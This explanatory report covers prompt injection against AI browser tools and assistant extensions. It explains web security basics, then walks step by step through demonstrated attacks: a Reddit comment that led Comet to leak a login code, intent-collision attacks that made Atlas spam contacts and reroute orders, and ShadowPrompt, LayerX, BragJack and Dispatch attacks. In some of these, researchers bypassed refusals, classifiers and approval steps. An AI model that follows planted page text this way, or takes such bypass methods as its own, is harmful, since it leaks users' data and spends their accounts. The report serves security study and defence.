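# Prompt injection in AI browser tools that write to web pages, and the exposure of session cookies and form data

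## What is an AI browser tool, and what normally protects a logged-in session?

An AI browser tool uses a language model to read the web pages open in a person's browser and, in many cases, to click, type and submit forms. Examples include ChatGPT Atlas, Gemini in Chrome and the Claude in Chrome extension. The tool usually works in a browser where the user is already signed in to email, banking and work accounts, so anyone who can steer the tool can reach those accounts. One way to steer it is through prompt injection, where the model follows text from an untrusted source, such as a web page, as if the user had written it.

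*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) describes an attack that begins when a user opens a page and asks the tool for a summary. The page contains a planted instruction, a form, and a frame showing a page from a different site with text private to that user. The tool summarises everything, including the private text, and types the summary into the form, which automatically submits it to the attacker. Roesner and Kohlbrenner, computer scientists at the University of Washington, carried out this attack on test pages against ChatGPT Atlas in its Agent Mode in early 2026.

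An ordinary browser would not have let the outer page read a word of the inner one. Several separate mechanisms stand behind that protection.

### The page in memory

A browser turns a page's HTML into a tree of objects called the Document Object Model, or DOM, and draws the page from that tree. Every heading, paragraph, button and text box is a node in the tree. A script can look up a node, change its text, attach a new node or remove an old one, according to *Document Object Model (DOM)* on MDN, Mozilla's documentation for web developers. Nodes can also have event handlers, which are pieces of code that run when something happens to the node, such as a click.

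Text that a person types into a field becomes available through the DOM, where a script with access to the field can read or overwrite it. The security of that text therefore depends largely on which scripts have access.

### Origins and the same-origin policy

Browsers decide that by origin, which is the combination of scheme (the "https" at the front of an address), host name and port (a number that identifies a channel on the server, which most addresses leave out). The folder and file name at the end of an address don't affect its origin. The table compares some addresses with `https://www.example.com:443`, following *"Same-site" and "same-origin"*, a page of Google's developer guidance on web.dev. It also covers the site, a looser grouping than the origin that matters for cookies.

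| Address | Same origin? | Same site? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `https://www.example.com` | Yes | Yes | https implies port 443 |
| `https://login.example.com:443` | No | Yes | Different subdomain |
| `https://www.example.com:80` | No | Yes | Different port |
| `http://www.example.com:443` | No | No | Different scheme |
| `https://www.evil.com:443` | No | No | Different domain |

A site is the scheme plus the part of the host name that one owner registers, here `example.com`. Many people have their own pages under shared endings such as `github.io`, so browsers use a public list to tell which part of the host name belongs to each owner.

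The same-origin policy stops scripts of one origin from reading another origin's data. The browser labels each script with the origin of the page it runs in and each piece of data with the origin of the page it came from, and refuses access unless the two match. *Same Origin Policy*, from the web standards body W3C, states that "there is no single same-origin policy", because the details vary between browser features. The rules share a common purpose, which is to let people visit untrusted sites without those sites interfering with their sessions at honest ones.

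The policy restricts reading much more than display. A page may show images, run scripts and open frames from other origins, as web.dev points out. In the opening case, the attacker's page could show the private page in a frame but could not by itself read what the frame contained.

The policy also does not apply to people. Someone who copies a figure from a bank's page and pastes it into another site's form breaks no rule, because the browser treats the copying as the user's own decision. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* on this difference between manual and automated transfers. An AI browser tool does not fit neatly into either category. It is software, but it reads and types the way a person does, and the browser has no script to check. The paper describes a version of the opening case with no attacker. The user asks for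 a summary of the current page in a text box on that page, and the tool includes the contents of a frame from another origin, which puts that origin's data into the page's form. This can happen even between pages that are not open at the same time, because the tool keeps a history of what it has read and can still use text from one page when it fills in a form on the next.

### How a cookie keeps a user logged in

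The protocol that carries web pages treats each request separately, so a server needs a way to recognise a user who has already logged in. It uses a cookie, a short string that it sends to the browser and the browser returns with later requests. *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), the latest text of the cookie standard that the IESG approved in *Protocol Action* (2025), gives an example. The server's reply sets a cookie named SID to a string of sixteen letters and digits, and the browser sends the same string with every later request. If SID is a session cookie, the server accepts that string in place of the password until the cookie expires.

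An attacker can exploit a session cookie in two ways. In cookie theft, the attacker learns the cookie's value and uses it from another machine. In session riding, the attacker gets the victim's own browser to make requests with the cookie attached, without ever seeing its value.

A site can attach settings to a cookie that make both harder:

- HttpOnly hides the value from scripts in the page, while the browser goes on sending it with requests. MDN's *Secure cookie configuration* recommends it for every cookie that scripts do not need, and for session identifiers in particular.
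- Secure limits the cookie to encrypted connections. Google's *Cookie attributes* gives the reason: it helps against an attacker who sits between browser and server and intercepts the traffic.
- SameSite governs requests that start from a different site. With the value Strict, the browser leaves the cookie out of all of them, even when the user follows a link. With Lax it leaves the cookie out of most, but sends it when the user arrives by a link.

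Limiting a cookie's lifetime also helps protect a session. A cookie without an expiry date lasts until the user closes the browser. MDN advises making session identifiers expire as quickly as possible, although one of its examples lasts thirty days.

A cookie's scope is not the same as an origin. All ports on a host share cookies, even though the same-origin policy keeps the ports apart, and Bingler and colleagues list this among the historical flaws of cookies. A server can also widen a cookie's scope to cover every subdomain. None of the three settings restricts a tool that acts from inside the session, on the site's own pages.

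### Two classic attacks and a second line of defence

In cross-site scripting (XSS), an attacker gets their own script into a trusted site's page, for instance through a comment field whose contents the site fails to sanitize. The script runs with the site's origin, so the same-origin policy doesn't stop it from reading whatever the site shows the user. HttpOnly still prevents the script from reading the session cookie's value.

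In cross-site request forgery, a type of session riding, a hostile site causes the browser to send a request to a trusted site. The attacker chooses the target and the parameters, and the browser adds the user's cookies. MDN calls the SameSite cookie attribute a partial defence against this. Servers usually also check that the request came from their own form. Hossen (2026) observes in *The Agent Clicks Approve* that this check cannot distinguish an AI tool from its user, because the tool opens and submits that same form.

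Content Security Policy is a set of rules that a site sends with a page to tell the browser which scripts may run there, where the page may load resources from, and which origins may show the page in a frame. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026) describes it as a way to reduce the harm from an injected script and states explicitly that it does not replace cleaning the input.

These rules also limit the opening case, which works only if the private page allows framing and still receives its cookies inside another site's frame. Roesner and Kohlbrenner acknowledge that framed pages on the modern web seldom contain secrets for these reasons. They worry more about the reverse case, in which a hostile advertisement in a small frame obtains the text of the page around it. The user opened that page on purpose and is logged in as usual. They got this version to work on Atlas as well.

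### Kinds of tool

Some assistants are built into the browser. OpenAI and Perplexity designed their browsers, Atlas and Comet, around an assistant, while Google, Microsoft, Brave and Mozilla added assistants to existing browsers. Their abilities vary widely. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested seven products in late January and early February 2026, Firefox's assistant received only the outer page's text, and only after the user pressed a button to summarise it. Copilot in Edge could read several tabs at once but could not click or type. Atlas in Agent Mode and Comet would fill in text fields on request, and Gemini in Chrome gained that ability during the study.

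A browser extension is an add-on that the user installs, such as Claude in Chrome, the seventh product in the study. Claude in Chrome has permission to work on pages of every domain, and it was the only one of the seven that would run its own JavaScript in a page, including in frames from other origins. The boundary between products is shifting, though, as Anthropic has begun to put a separate browser inside its desktop application, according to its *Get started with Claude in Chrome*.

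Automation frameworks are software libraries and servers that let a program control a browser. *Building Browser Agents* (Vardanyan, 2025) discusses the open-source framework Browser Use and two servers, Playwright MCP and Chrome DevTools MCP, that let any model control a browser through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between models and tools. How much is at stake depends on whether the framework starts a blank browser with no accounts in it or works in one where the user is signed in.

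Finally, a website's owner can embed an assistant in the site, such as a support chatbot in an online shop. It normally has access to only that site, not the user's other tabs. If the owner loads it as a script, it runs with the site's origin and can reach everything on the page. If it sits in a frame loaded from the supplier's site, the same-origin policy separates it from the rest of the page.

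Tools of the first two kinds normally have access to the user's accounts. All seven products in the Washington study could read pages as they appeared to the signed-in user, although Atlas's Agent Mode could do so only after the user had switched on a logged-in setting. *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, makes the general point that an AI agent added to a browser gets the same access to data and credentials as the browser has.

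### The read-and-act loop

Tools that act on web pages work in much the same way internally. Hossen describes a cycle in which the software converts the current page into a form the model can process, the model returns one or more actions (navigate, click, type, finish), and the software carries them out in the browser. The software then reads the page again.

The software rarely sends the model the page's raw HTML. In Vardanyan's example, a single text box labelled "Total Weight (kg)" took more than a hundred lines of HTML. Browsers also keep an accessibility tree, a stripped-down version of the page meant for screen readers. It describes the same box and its heading in a few lines, with a role, a label and a reference number, here 39. To fill in the box, the model returns a command to type text into element 39. Many tools add screenshots because the accessibility tree misses controls that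 a site's developers never labelled.

Claude in Chrome shows how the parts fit together. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome*, a threat analysis from a security company's research group, identifies four:

- a service worker, which runs in the background and keeps track of the task;
- content scripts, which the extension places inside web pages to read the DOM and act on it;
- the side panel, where the user types requests and watches progress;
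- a link to Anthropic's servers, which takes page content to the model and brings back its instructions.

sshh12 (2026), in *Claude for Chrome Extension Internals (v1.0.56)*, traced a request through the extension's source code. The extension sends the model the user's request, standing instructions from Anthropic, the addresses and titles of the tabs in use, and descriptions of the available tools, of which that version had 21. Suppose the model calls the tool for reading a page. The extension checks whether the user has allowed this on the domain in question, builds an accessibility tree of up to 50,000 characters and adds it to the conversation. The page's text now sits alongside the user's own request, which is what gives prompt injection its opening. Next the model might call the form-filling tool with an element's reference and a value. The extension sets the value and triggers the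 events that normally follow typing, so that the page's own code responds. The cycle stops when the model replies without calling a tool.

Zenity Labs attribute clicks to the content scripts, whereas sshh12 found that mouse clicks and keystrokes go through Chrome's debugging interface. Anthropic's list of permissions supports sshh12's finding, because the extension requests the "debugger" permission so that Claude can click, type and take screenshots. Either way, the website cannot distinguish the tool's actions from those of the logged-in user, as Zenity Labs stress.

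Some of these internals will have changed since sshh12 published the notes in March 2026. On most plans, the side panel now runs as a session of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent product, and users can start a task in the browser and continue it on a phone.

### Three meanings of "writing to the DOM"

Discussions of these tools use the phrase for three different events, and the attacker needs something different in each.

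Most often the tool changes a page by typing into a field, clicking, submitting a form, inserting content or, if it can execute scripts, running JavaScript that the model has written. This is a DOM write in the strict sense. An attacker has to influence what the model decides to do, and the damage is possible because the tool acts with the user's own authority on that page.

The phrase can also refer to the display of the AI's answer. A chat window is usually part of a web page, so some code has to insert the model's words into the page's DOM. The browser only displays words inserted as plain text, but it interprets words inserted as HTML, so active content in an answer can run a script with the origin of the surrounding page. This is ordinary XSS, caused by a fault in the code that handles the model's output, and it can happen even if the model has no tools.

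In the remaining case, a script writes into the AI's input box, rather than the AI writing to the page. That box is often an ordinary page node, so a script that can reach it can enter text and trigger the send button, just as MDN's beginner's example fills a text area when someone clicks a button. The model then receives the attacker's text as user input, so the attacker doesn't need to hide text on a web page.

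## How does text on a web page become an instruction to the tool?

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. For an AI browser tool, the sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of the page. The model predicts each new token from everything before it, so a sentence on the page can affect its answer or next action just as a sentence from the user can.

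Developers put markers in the sequence to show where the user's words end and the page begins. But the markers are tokens too, and no separate mechanism makes the model follow only the user's instructions. According to a passage that Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes on a blog, models have no way to mark a token's privileges, and attackers can write their own markers.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field and a carelessly written site passes them to its database. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which separate commands from data so that the database never treats what a visitor typed as a command. A language model has no equivalent, because inside the model, NCSC writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". NCSC concludes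 that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) reports an attempt to measure what, besides role markers, influences who a model treats as the speaker. In ordinary training conversations, the markers and the style of writing always go together, since text marked as the user's also reads like a user's question. To separate the two, the researchers wrapped identical passages of neutral web text in each of five role markers. They used these to build probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal state. The probes could pick up only the marker because nothing else differed. When the researchers then tested text whose style and marker disagreed, the style had more influence on the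 probes' results. The probes classified text that imitated a user as the user's, whatever its marker. The position of the text and a plain statement about who was speaking had similar effects.

Whoever writes a web page controls all of these cues. Training and detectors can make a model less likely to follow planted text, but the model still receives the page and the user's request in the same stream.

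### Four views of one page

The text that reaches the model depends on how the tool converts the page. Suppose a shop's review page has a heading, one real review, a picture and a button, and someone has added a paragraph of white text on a white background, addressed to AI assistants. In simplified HTML, with a placeholder for the planted words, the page looks like this:

```
<h1>Alder kettle: reviews</h1>
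<p>Boils fast, but the lid sticks.</p>
<p style="color:white">[planted instruction]</p>
<img src="kettle.jpg" alt="Kettle on a hob">
<button>Write a review</button>
```

A person sees the heading, the review, a slightly large gap, the picture and the button, and a screenshot gives the model the same view. A tool that sends the raw HTML or DOM gives the model the planted words together with the style setting that makes them invisible. Extracted text, which a tool produces by stripping out the tags, keeps the words and loses the setting:

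```
Alder kettle: reviews
Boils fast, but the lid sticks.
[planted instruction]
Write a review
```

The planted line now looks just like the review above it. The accessibility tree does no better in this case, because a screen reader would read white text aloud and the tree does not normally record colours:

```
heading "Alder kettle: reviews"
paragraph "Boils fast, but the lid sticks."
paragraph "[planted instruction]"
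image "Kettle on a hob"
button "Write a review" [12]
```

Results differ for other hiding places. The table shows whether the planted words usually appear in each view, though products build these views differently.

| Where the planted words are | Raw HTML | Extracted text | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White text on a white background | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A paragraph that the page tells the browser not to display | Yes | Often | No | No |
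| A comment in the HTML | Yes | No | No | No |
| An image's text description | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Words drawn inside a picture | No | No | No | Yes |

A tool that combines several views of a page receives any text that appears in at least one of them. Comet works from the rendered HTML and picks out the interactive elements, according to Zenity Labs' *PerplexedBrowser*. Zenity Labs found in *Grand Theft Atlas* that Atlas reads one screenful at a time, scrolling to reach the next. The user's request also affects the risk. Cohen (2025), in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing*, singles out summaries and question answering as risky because these features take in the whole page, including hidden elements, comments and metadata. In Cohen's preliminary tests, which used another model to keep varying the attack, 73% of attempts against page summaries succeeded.

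*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) tested how much the form in which a model receives a page matters. The researchers took 100 different planted instructions from live sites and asked 13 models to summarise the page around each one. Every model received every page in four forms, including a snapshot made with the automation library Playwright, which preserves the page's structure much as an accessibility tree does.

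| Form of the page | Model followed the planted instruction | Model failed to give a usable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Text with the tags stripped out | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Playwright snapshot | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| HTML | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| Full server response, with headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

Khodayari and colleagues think that markup helps the model by showing that the text was hidden, a clue that plain text removes. The figures for HTML and full responses are low partly because many of those inputs were too long for the smaller models to process. Comparing plain text with snapshots is fairer, but the snapshots may have left out some of the planted text, which would lower the rate simply because the model never received it.

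Small models were the most susceptible, following 8% of the instructions in plain text. In six runs, a model identified the planted instruction as an attack and followed it anyway. The experiment measured only whether planted text changed a summary, because it did not include screenshots and the models had no tools.

### Where planted text can sit

An attacker can put the text on their own page, but then has to bring the user there. It is often easier to add text to a site the user already visits, through a product review, forum comment, job advert or direct message. In the part of their data that came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, Khodayari and colleagues traced 80.6% of planted instructions to the site's own operator, 17.6% to material such as job postings that others had published on a platform, and 1.8% to users' comments. The archive skips most social media, so the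 share from users' comments is probably higher in the places where people use browser tools.

Adverts bring in text from another party, usually in a frame with a different origin. The University of Washington tests showed that a tool may read that frame together with the surrounding page.

Webmail, calendars and shared documents let strangers put text in the user's own account. In *PerplexedBrowser*, Zenity Labs sent a user an ordinary-looking calendar invitation with instructions far down in the description, where few people would scroll. When the user asked Comet to accept the meeting, it read the whole description and followed the instructions to an outside website, then opened files on the user's computer and sent their contents to the attacker. Perplexity later changed the code to block the tool's access to local files, and Zenity Labs confirmed in February 2026 that the fix worked.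 Fortune reports that soon after Atlas launched in October 2025, researchers steered it with a few words in a Google Doc.

An image can carry text in the description that a site supplies for screen readers or in the picture itself, which matters when a tool takes screenshots. *Fooling AI Agents* (2026), a report by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a page that rendered its instruction as a picture, so the words never appeared as text in the DOM. Some automated readers still recover such words through character recognition.

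Attackers can also put instructions in the web address, a less obvious place. The part after a # sign, called the fragment, normally tells the browser which part of a page to show, and the browser does not send it to the server. If an attacker adds words there in a link to an honest site, the page loads normally and the site's owner sees nothing unusual, but a tool that gives the model the full address also gives it the added words. Unit 42 mention a published version of this attack called HashJack, and Cohen lists the path, the query and even the domain name as other parts of the address that could carry instructions.

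Atlas had a related weakness in its address bar, which accepts both web addresses and requests to the assistant. According to Futurism, the security firm NeuralTrust found that if a user pasted in a malformed address containing instructions, Atlas treated the whole text as the user's own request.

Scripts can also add text to the DOM after the page first arrives, for example when more comments load as the reader scrolls. The page that Unit 42 describes used a script to assemble its instruction in the browser after a delay. A scanner that inspects only the HTML sent by the server will miss such text, so a check is more reliable if it examines the same view that the model receives, at the moment the model receives it.

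### The Comet case

In July 2025, researchers at Brave found that a comment on Reddit could take control of Perplexity's Comet browser. Brave was examining competing products while developing its own assistant. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, describe the attack as follows:

1. The attacker posts a comment containing instructions behind a spoiler tag, which covers the text until a reader clicks on it.
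2. A user opens the thread and presses Comet's button for summarising the page. Comet sends part of the page to its model without distinguishing it from the user's request.
3. Following the comment, Comet opens the user's Perplexity account page and reads the email address there.
4. Comet starts a new login with that address, which makes Perplexity email a one-time code to the user.
5. Comet opens Gmail, where the user is already signed in, and reads the code.
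6. Comet posts the address and the code as a reply to the original comment, where the attacker can read them.

The attacker could then log in to the victim's Perplexity account. The victim did nothing after pressing the summary button. The attacker never needed to obtain a session cookie, because Comet used the existing Gmail session from inside the browser and the stolen code gave the attacker a new session elsewhere.

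Comet could properly do each step for a user, so Perplexity had no single faulty operation to remove. Brave reported the problem on 25 July. Perplexity released a first fix two days later, and Brave found it incomplete the next day. Tests on 13 August suggested that a further fix had worked, and Brave published its findings a week later. Chaikin and Sahib then added a note that more testing had shown the attack was still not fully blocked.

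### Intent Collision

The Reddit comment's instructions to Comet had nothing to do with summarising a thread, so a model or a filter could in principle have noticed the mismatch. Zenity Labs have since focused on attacks in which the planted text presents the attacker's goal as a step towards the user's.

*PerplexedBrowser* calls this intent collision, which it defines as the tool merging a harmless request and an attacker's instructions "into a single execution plan", with no reliable way to tell them apart. In the calendar attack, the planted text presented the visit to the attacker's website as part of accepting the meeting. This is still prompt injection, but a safety check that tests whether an action serves the user's request may approve the attacker's action, because the planted text makes it look like part of that request.

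Zenity Labs presented a wider set of these attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. The presentation covered Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, Atlas and Microsoft's Edge, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*. *Grand Theft Atlas* gives the details for Atlas, which Zenity Labs considers the best protected AI browser it has tested.

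Both demonstrations began with a planted comment under a post on X. The user asked Atlas to sign up for a newsletter mentioned in the thread, and the comment sent Atlas to a site the researchers controlled, which presented further tasks as part of the sign-up. In the first demonstration, Atlas went on to WhatsApp Web and sent a phishing message from the user's account to all of their contacts. In the second, it went to Amazon, filled a cart and changed the delivery address to the attacker's.

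The researchers got past several of Atlas's classifiers and a confirmation step, but not a rule in Atlas's code that stops it from pressing the final purchase button. Instead, they had Atlas ask Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant, to place the order, and Rufus did.

Zenity Labs call these "0-click" attacks because the victim only has to make an ordinary request, but that request must still take Atlas to a thread containing a planted comment. The account gives no success rate, so it shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work on the public. Attackers can improve their chances by testing the text on their own copy of a browser as often as they like before using it on anyone else. Zenity Labs did this with two Google accounts, one for the attacker and one for the victim, and remark that so much testing is conspicuous and gives vendors a chance to detect it.

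Zenity Labs reported the Atlas findings to OpenAI in January 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged the risk in February but had not released a patch when the account appeared in August. Zenity Labs says this is because the weakness lies in the design of a browser that reads content and acts on it, and recommends firm limits in code on what the tool can do. Zenity Labs has an interest in that conclusion because it sells security products for AI agents, but the conclusion is consistent with what the NCSC says about the models themselves.

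### Injections on live websites

The Comet and Atlas attacks were researchers' demonstrations. Unit 42 looked for instructions that other people had planted on live sites, and published the results in March 2026. The examples come from data collected by the company's own security products and systems. The report does not give the number of pages examined or injections found, so its percentages show the mix of cases but not how common injections are on the web.

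| How the page carried the instruction | Share |
|---|---|
| Visible text, often in a footer | 37.8% |
| Inside an HTML attribute, where the browser does not display it | 19.8% |
| Style rules that stop the browser from displaying the text | 16.9% |
| Text or its container shrunk to nothing | 6.5% |
| Text in the same colour as the background | 4.9% |
| Text positioned outside the visible page | 3.5% |
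| Other methods | 10.6% |

(The report's chart puts the figure for attributes at 18.6%, but the shares add up to 100% only with the 19.8% given in its text.)

The most common aim, at 28.6%, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2%, and attempts to get past AI content moderation 9.5%. Several of the twelve cases that Unit 42 describe individually would matter for a browser tool with access to a payment account. The instructions on one page were to buy running shoes, on another to make a donation, and on two related sites to send $5,000 through PayPal. Others were to write a flattering review of a spa or give a favourable verdict on a job candidate.

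The most elaborate example, which Unit 42 first reported in December 2025, was a scam advertisement for "military glasses". The page contained 24 attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve the advert, hidden in different ways in case some failed. Unit 42 describes it as the first known attack of its kind on a live site, but knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack worked against a deployed ad-checking system. It rates the severity of every example by what the attacker intended, so a page that orders an AI system to delete a database counts as critical even if no system has obeyed it. The examples support Unit 42's claim that attackers are "actively" using the technique, but the report does not document a victim who lost money or data.

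Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 Common Crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions, then checked the matches to remove tutorials and articles about prompt injection. They found 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages in every million. The true number is higher, because the search could not find instructions that used unusual wording, were written in most languages other than English, or appeared inside images.

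Further examples from two internet scanning services brought the collection to 15,387 instructions, 87% of which were invisible to people. This share is much higher than in Unit 42's data, largely because about half of the instructions were in the headers that a server sends before the page. Those headers are not part of the DOM, so a browser tool that reads only the DOM would never receive them. Most of the instructions seemed to target crawlers and data scrapers, which many website owners wanted to disrupt, detect or forbid from reusing content. Only 13 were meant to extract secrets.

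Google also searched Common Crawl and sorted the matches with Gemini, then with human reviewers. Most were pranks, attempts at search promotion or warnings to AI crawlers. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025. Google repeated the search on several snapshots and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated because AI systems are now more valuable targets and attackers can automate more of their work.

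## Can a script or another extension give the tool orders directly?

Text planted on a page works only if the model mistakes it for an instruction, and vendors train their models to avoid that mistake. An attacker can get around this training by sending a prompt through the channel that carries the user's own commands, such as the chat box or the connection between a vendor's website and its extension. The model then receives the prompt as an ordinary user request. It may still refuse if the request looks harmful, but there is no suspicious page text to detect.

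*ThisBash Escape* (Weizman, 2026) calls an attack "prompt forcing" when the attacker controls this channel and can also read the model's replies. If the model doesn't comply at first, the attacker can pose as the user and send a reassuring reply. An attacker who has only left a comment on a web page normally can't do this.

### ShadowPrompt

In March 2026 the security company Koi described a flaw in the Claude in Chrome extension, which had over three million users. The extension accepted messages from Anthropic's website, a feature meant for a demonstration shown to new users. A message could contain a prompt, which the extension passed straight to Claude. The extension checked where each message came from but accepted every subdomain of claude.ai.

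One of those subdomains, a-cdn.claude.ai, hosted CAPTCHA puzzles, which test whether a visitor is human. Another company, Arkose Labs, supplied them. Koi found that an old version of one puzzle component was still online and had an XSS flaw that the current version lacked. An attack, which Koi named ShadowPrompt, would go as follows:

1. Someone who has the extension visits the attacker's page, which loads the old component in an invisible frame.
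2. The page sends the component new wording for the puzzle. The component never checks who sent it.
3. The component inserts the wording as HTML instead of plain text, so a script hidden in it runs with the origin of a-cdn.claude.ai.
4. The script sends a prompt to the extension.
5. The extension recognises a claude.ai subdomain and gives Claude the prompt as the user's request.

The victim didn't have to click anything and saw no permission request. In Koi's demonstration, a website used the attack to obtain a token that gave lasting access to the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts.

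The same-origin policy separates scripts on a-cdn.claude.ai from claude.ai. The extension's looser rule removed that separation, so a supplier's code could give Claude the same orders as Anthropic's own site could.

Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and Anthropic confirmed it the next day. On 15 January 2026, Anthropic released a version that accepts these messages only from exactly `https://claude.ai`. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later, because older copies of the extension remained exposed while the faulty component was online. Arkose Labs fixed the component on 19 February, 16 days after Koi reported it to the company.

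The exact check blocked other websites and subdomains, but it could not block a hostile script running on claude.ai itself, and other browser extensions can inject such a script.

### Writing into the chat box

In the simplest attack, an extension that can run scripts on a chatbot's page types into the input box and reads the answer, which requires no special message channel. LayerX, a browser security company, demonstrated this in 2025 using extensions with no special permissions, and called it Man-in-the-Prompt.

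In the first demonstration, the extension opened ChatGPT in a background tab, asked it a question, sent the answer to an outside server and deleted the chat. The second used the Gemini side panel that Google adds to Gmail, Docs and other Workspace applications. Gemini can search everything the user can access in Workspace, including files that colleagues have shared. LayerX's extension could query Gemini even when the user had closed the panel.

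Google did not consider this a software vulnerability, according to SecurityWeek's *Browser Extensions Pose Serious Threat to Gen-AI Tools Handling Sensitive Data*. LayerX agreed that it did not need a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities) and called it a general weakness. Chrome was working as designed, since extensions exist partly to change web pages. Some legitimate extensions also write into chat boxes, for example to insert saved prompts.

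### Three attempts to protect the Claude extension

In April 2026 LayerX found that an extension could also use the message channel that ShadowPrompt had used. LayerX's test extension ran a script as part of the claude.ai page. Messages from that script had the correct origin, so Claude in Chrome accepted them despite the January fix.

LayerX used Claude to share a private Google Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub repository and send an email from the user's account. It also had Claude summarise the last five emails, send the summary to an outside address and delete the sent message. Claude refused some actions and asked for confirmation of others, but LayerX bypassed both safeguards.

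LayerX reported this on 27 April. Anthropic replied the next day that it already knew of the problem and that the next release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. When version 1.0.70 came out on 6 May, LayerX found that part still in place. Anthropic had instead added approval requests in the side panel, which another extension cannot read or click. LayerX still bypassed them, even for users who had chosen to approve Claude's actions.

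In July the security company Manifold showed that the extension would accept a script's simulated click as a person's. Udinmwen (2026), in *Claude's AI assistant could be manipulated through browser extensions*, reports that another extension could use this to make Claude start tasks involving Gmail and calendars. The bypass took six lines of JavaScript and still worked after Manifold had alerted Anthropic several times.

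The January check identified which site a message came from, and the check that the simulated click defeated tested whether a person had acted. Neither check showed that the user wanted the task. The issue now affects more people because Anthropic made the extension generally available on all paid plans in August, according to GadgetBond's *Claude in Chrome is out of beta* (2026).

### BragJack

In September 2026, Forever Security, where Weizman works, showed that the problem extends beyond one vendor with BragJack, an attack that worked on five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) explains that all five divide the assistant into two parts. One part sits in the browser, where it can see the screen and act. The other runs on the company's servers and sends commands to the first through a web page that the browser part trusts. Comet uses perplexity.ai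 for this, and Chrome uses gemini.google.com.

The attacker's extension needed two common permissions, both used by ad blockers. One let it change web pages, and the other, declarativeNetRequest, let it alter the browser's network traffic. Together they let the extension put its own code into the trusted page and send commands as if it were the vendor.

| Product | What the extension gained | Vendor's response |
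|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Local files, camera, microphone, screenshots, browser profile | Fixed in January 2026; $7,000 bounty |
| Comet | Control of the agent, local files, screenshots, browser profile, browsing history | $7,000 bounty |
| Edge | Control of the agent | Fixed on 2 July 2026; $5,000 bounty |
| Opera Neon | Control of the agent | $900 bounty |
| Claude in Chrome | Control of the agent | $600 bounty |

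In one demonstration, control of the agent was enough to steal the user's emails by making it summarise them and send them out, according to *Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026).

The US cybersecurity agency CISA rated the severity of the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10, while the Edge flaw has a rating of 4.2. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude have no CVE and rest on Forever Security's own account. The Hacker News describes all five as demonstrations and reports no attacks on the public.

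Unit 42, which reported the Chrome case to Google on 23 October 2025, explains it more fully. Chrome deliberately lets extensions alter the Gemini website in an ordinary tab, where the site has no special access. When Chrome loaded the same site in its assistant panel, it gave the site access to files, screenshots, the camera and the microphone. Chrome had not stopped extensions from altering the site there, so an extension could gain the same access once the user opened the panel.

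### From the browser to the computer

An attack can reach beyond the browser if the assistant also works outside it. Claude's Dispatch feature lets people send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an application that can run commands on their computer. Weizman found that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai, although the website showed no link to the feature.

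An extension able to run scripts on claude.ai could therefore send tasks to the desktop application. The user had to be signed in to both, with Dispatch turned on, the computer awake and the application open. In Weizman's test, the extension overcame Claude's initial resistance and its approval step, and Claude installed a software package that opened the Calculator app. A hostile package could have stolen files or installed a backdoor, as far as Claude's permissions on the machine allowed.

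Weizman ran the test with the browser and the application on one computer. Dispatch connects devices, so an extension on a home computer might also reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account, but the researchers did not demonstrate this.

Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May 2026. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later, but closed the report as a duplicate of something its own staff had found. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the researchers in October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. The attack still worked in early November, and according to Anthropic's help page, existing users on some plans could keep the feature for now. Weizman says two other Claude features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but the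 article includes no test of either.

### What a malicious extension gains

Apart from ShadowPrompt, these attacks require a hostile extension in the victim's browser, and such an extension can do serious damage without an AI tool. For example, in 2026 researchers at the security company Socket identified 19 malicious extensions for Chrome and Edge. The campaign stole cryptocurrency, according to TechSpot's *Popular Chrome extensions were quietly weaponized to steal crypto from 80,000 users* (2026). Cubbins (2026) reports in *19 browser extensions were caught stripping browser security to steal passwords* that the extensions also disabled browser security controls and took saved logins.

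How much access an AI tool adds depends on what the extension could already reach. The table assumes the extension can run scripts only on the named sites, except in the Chrome case.

| Attack | The extension alone | Through the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's input box | Read and change the user's chats | Ask new questions in the user's account |
| Gemini panel in Gmail | Read and change the open Gmail page | Search mail, files and contacts across Workspace |
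| Claude in Chrome (LayerX) | Read and change claude.ai | Act in Gmail, Drive and GitHub |
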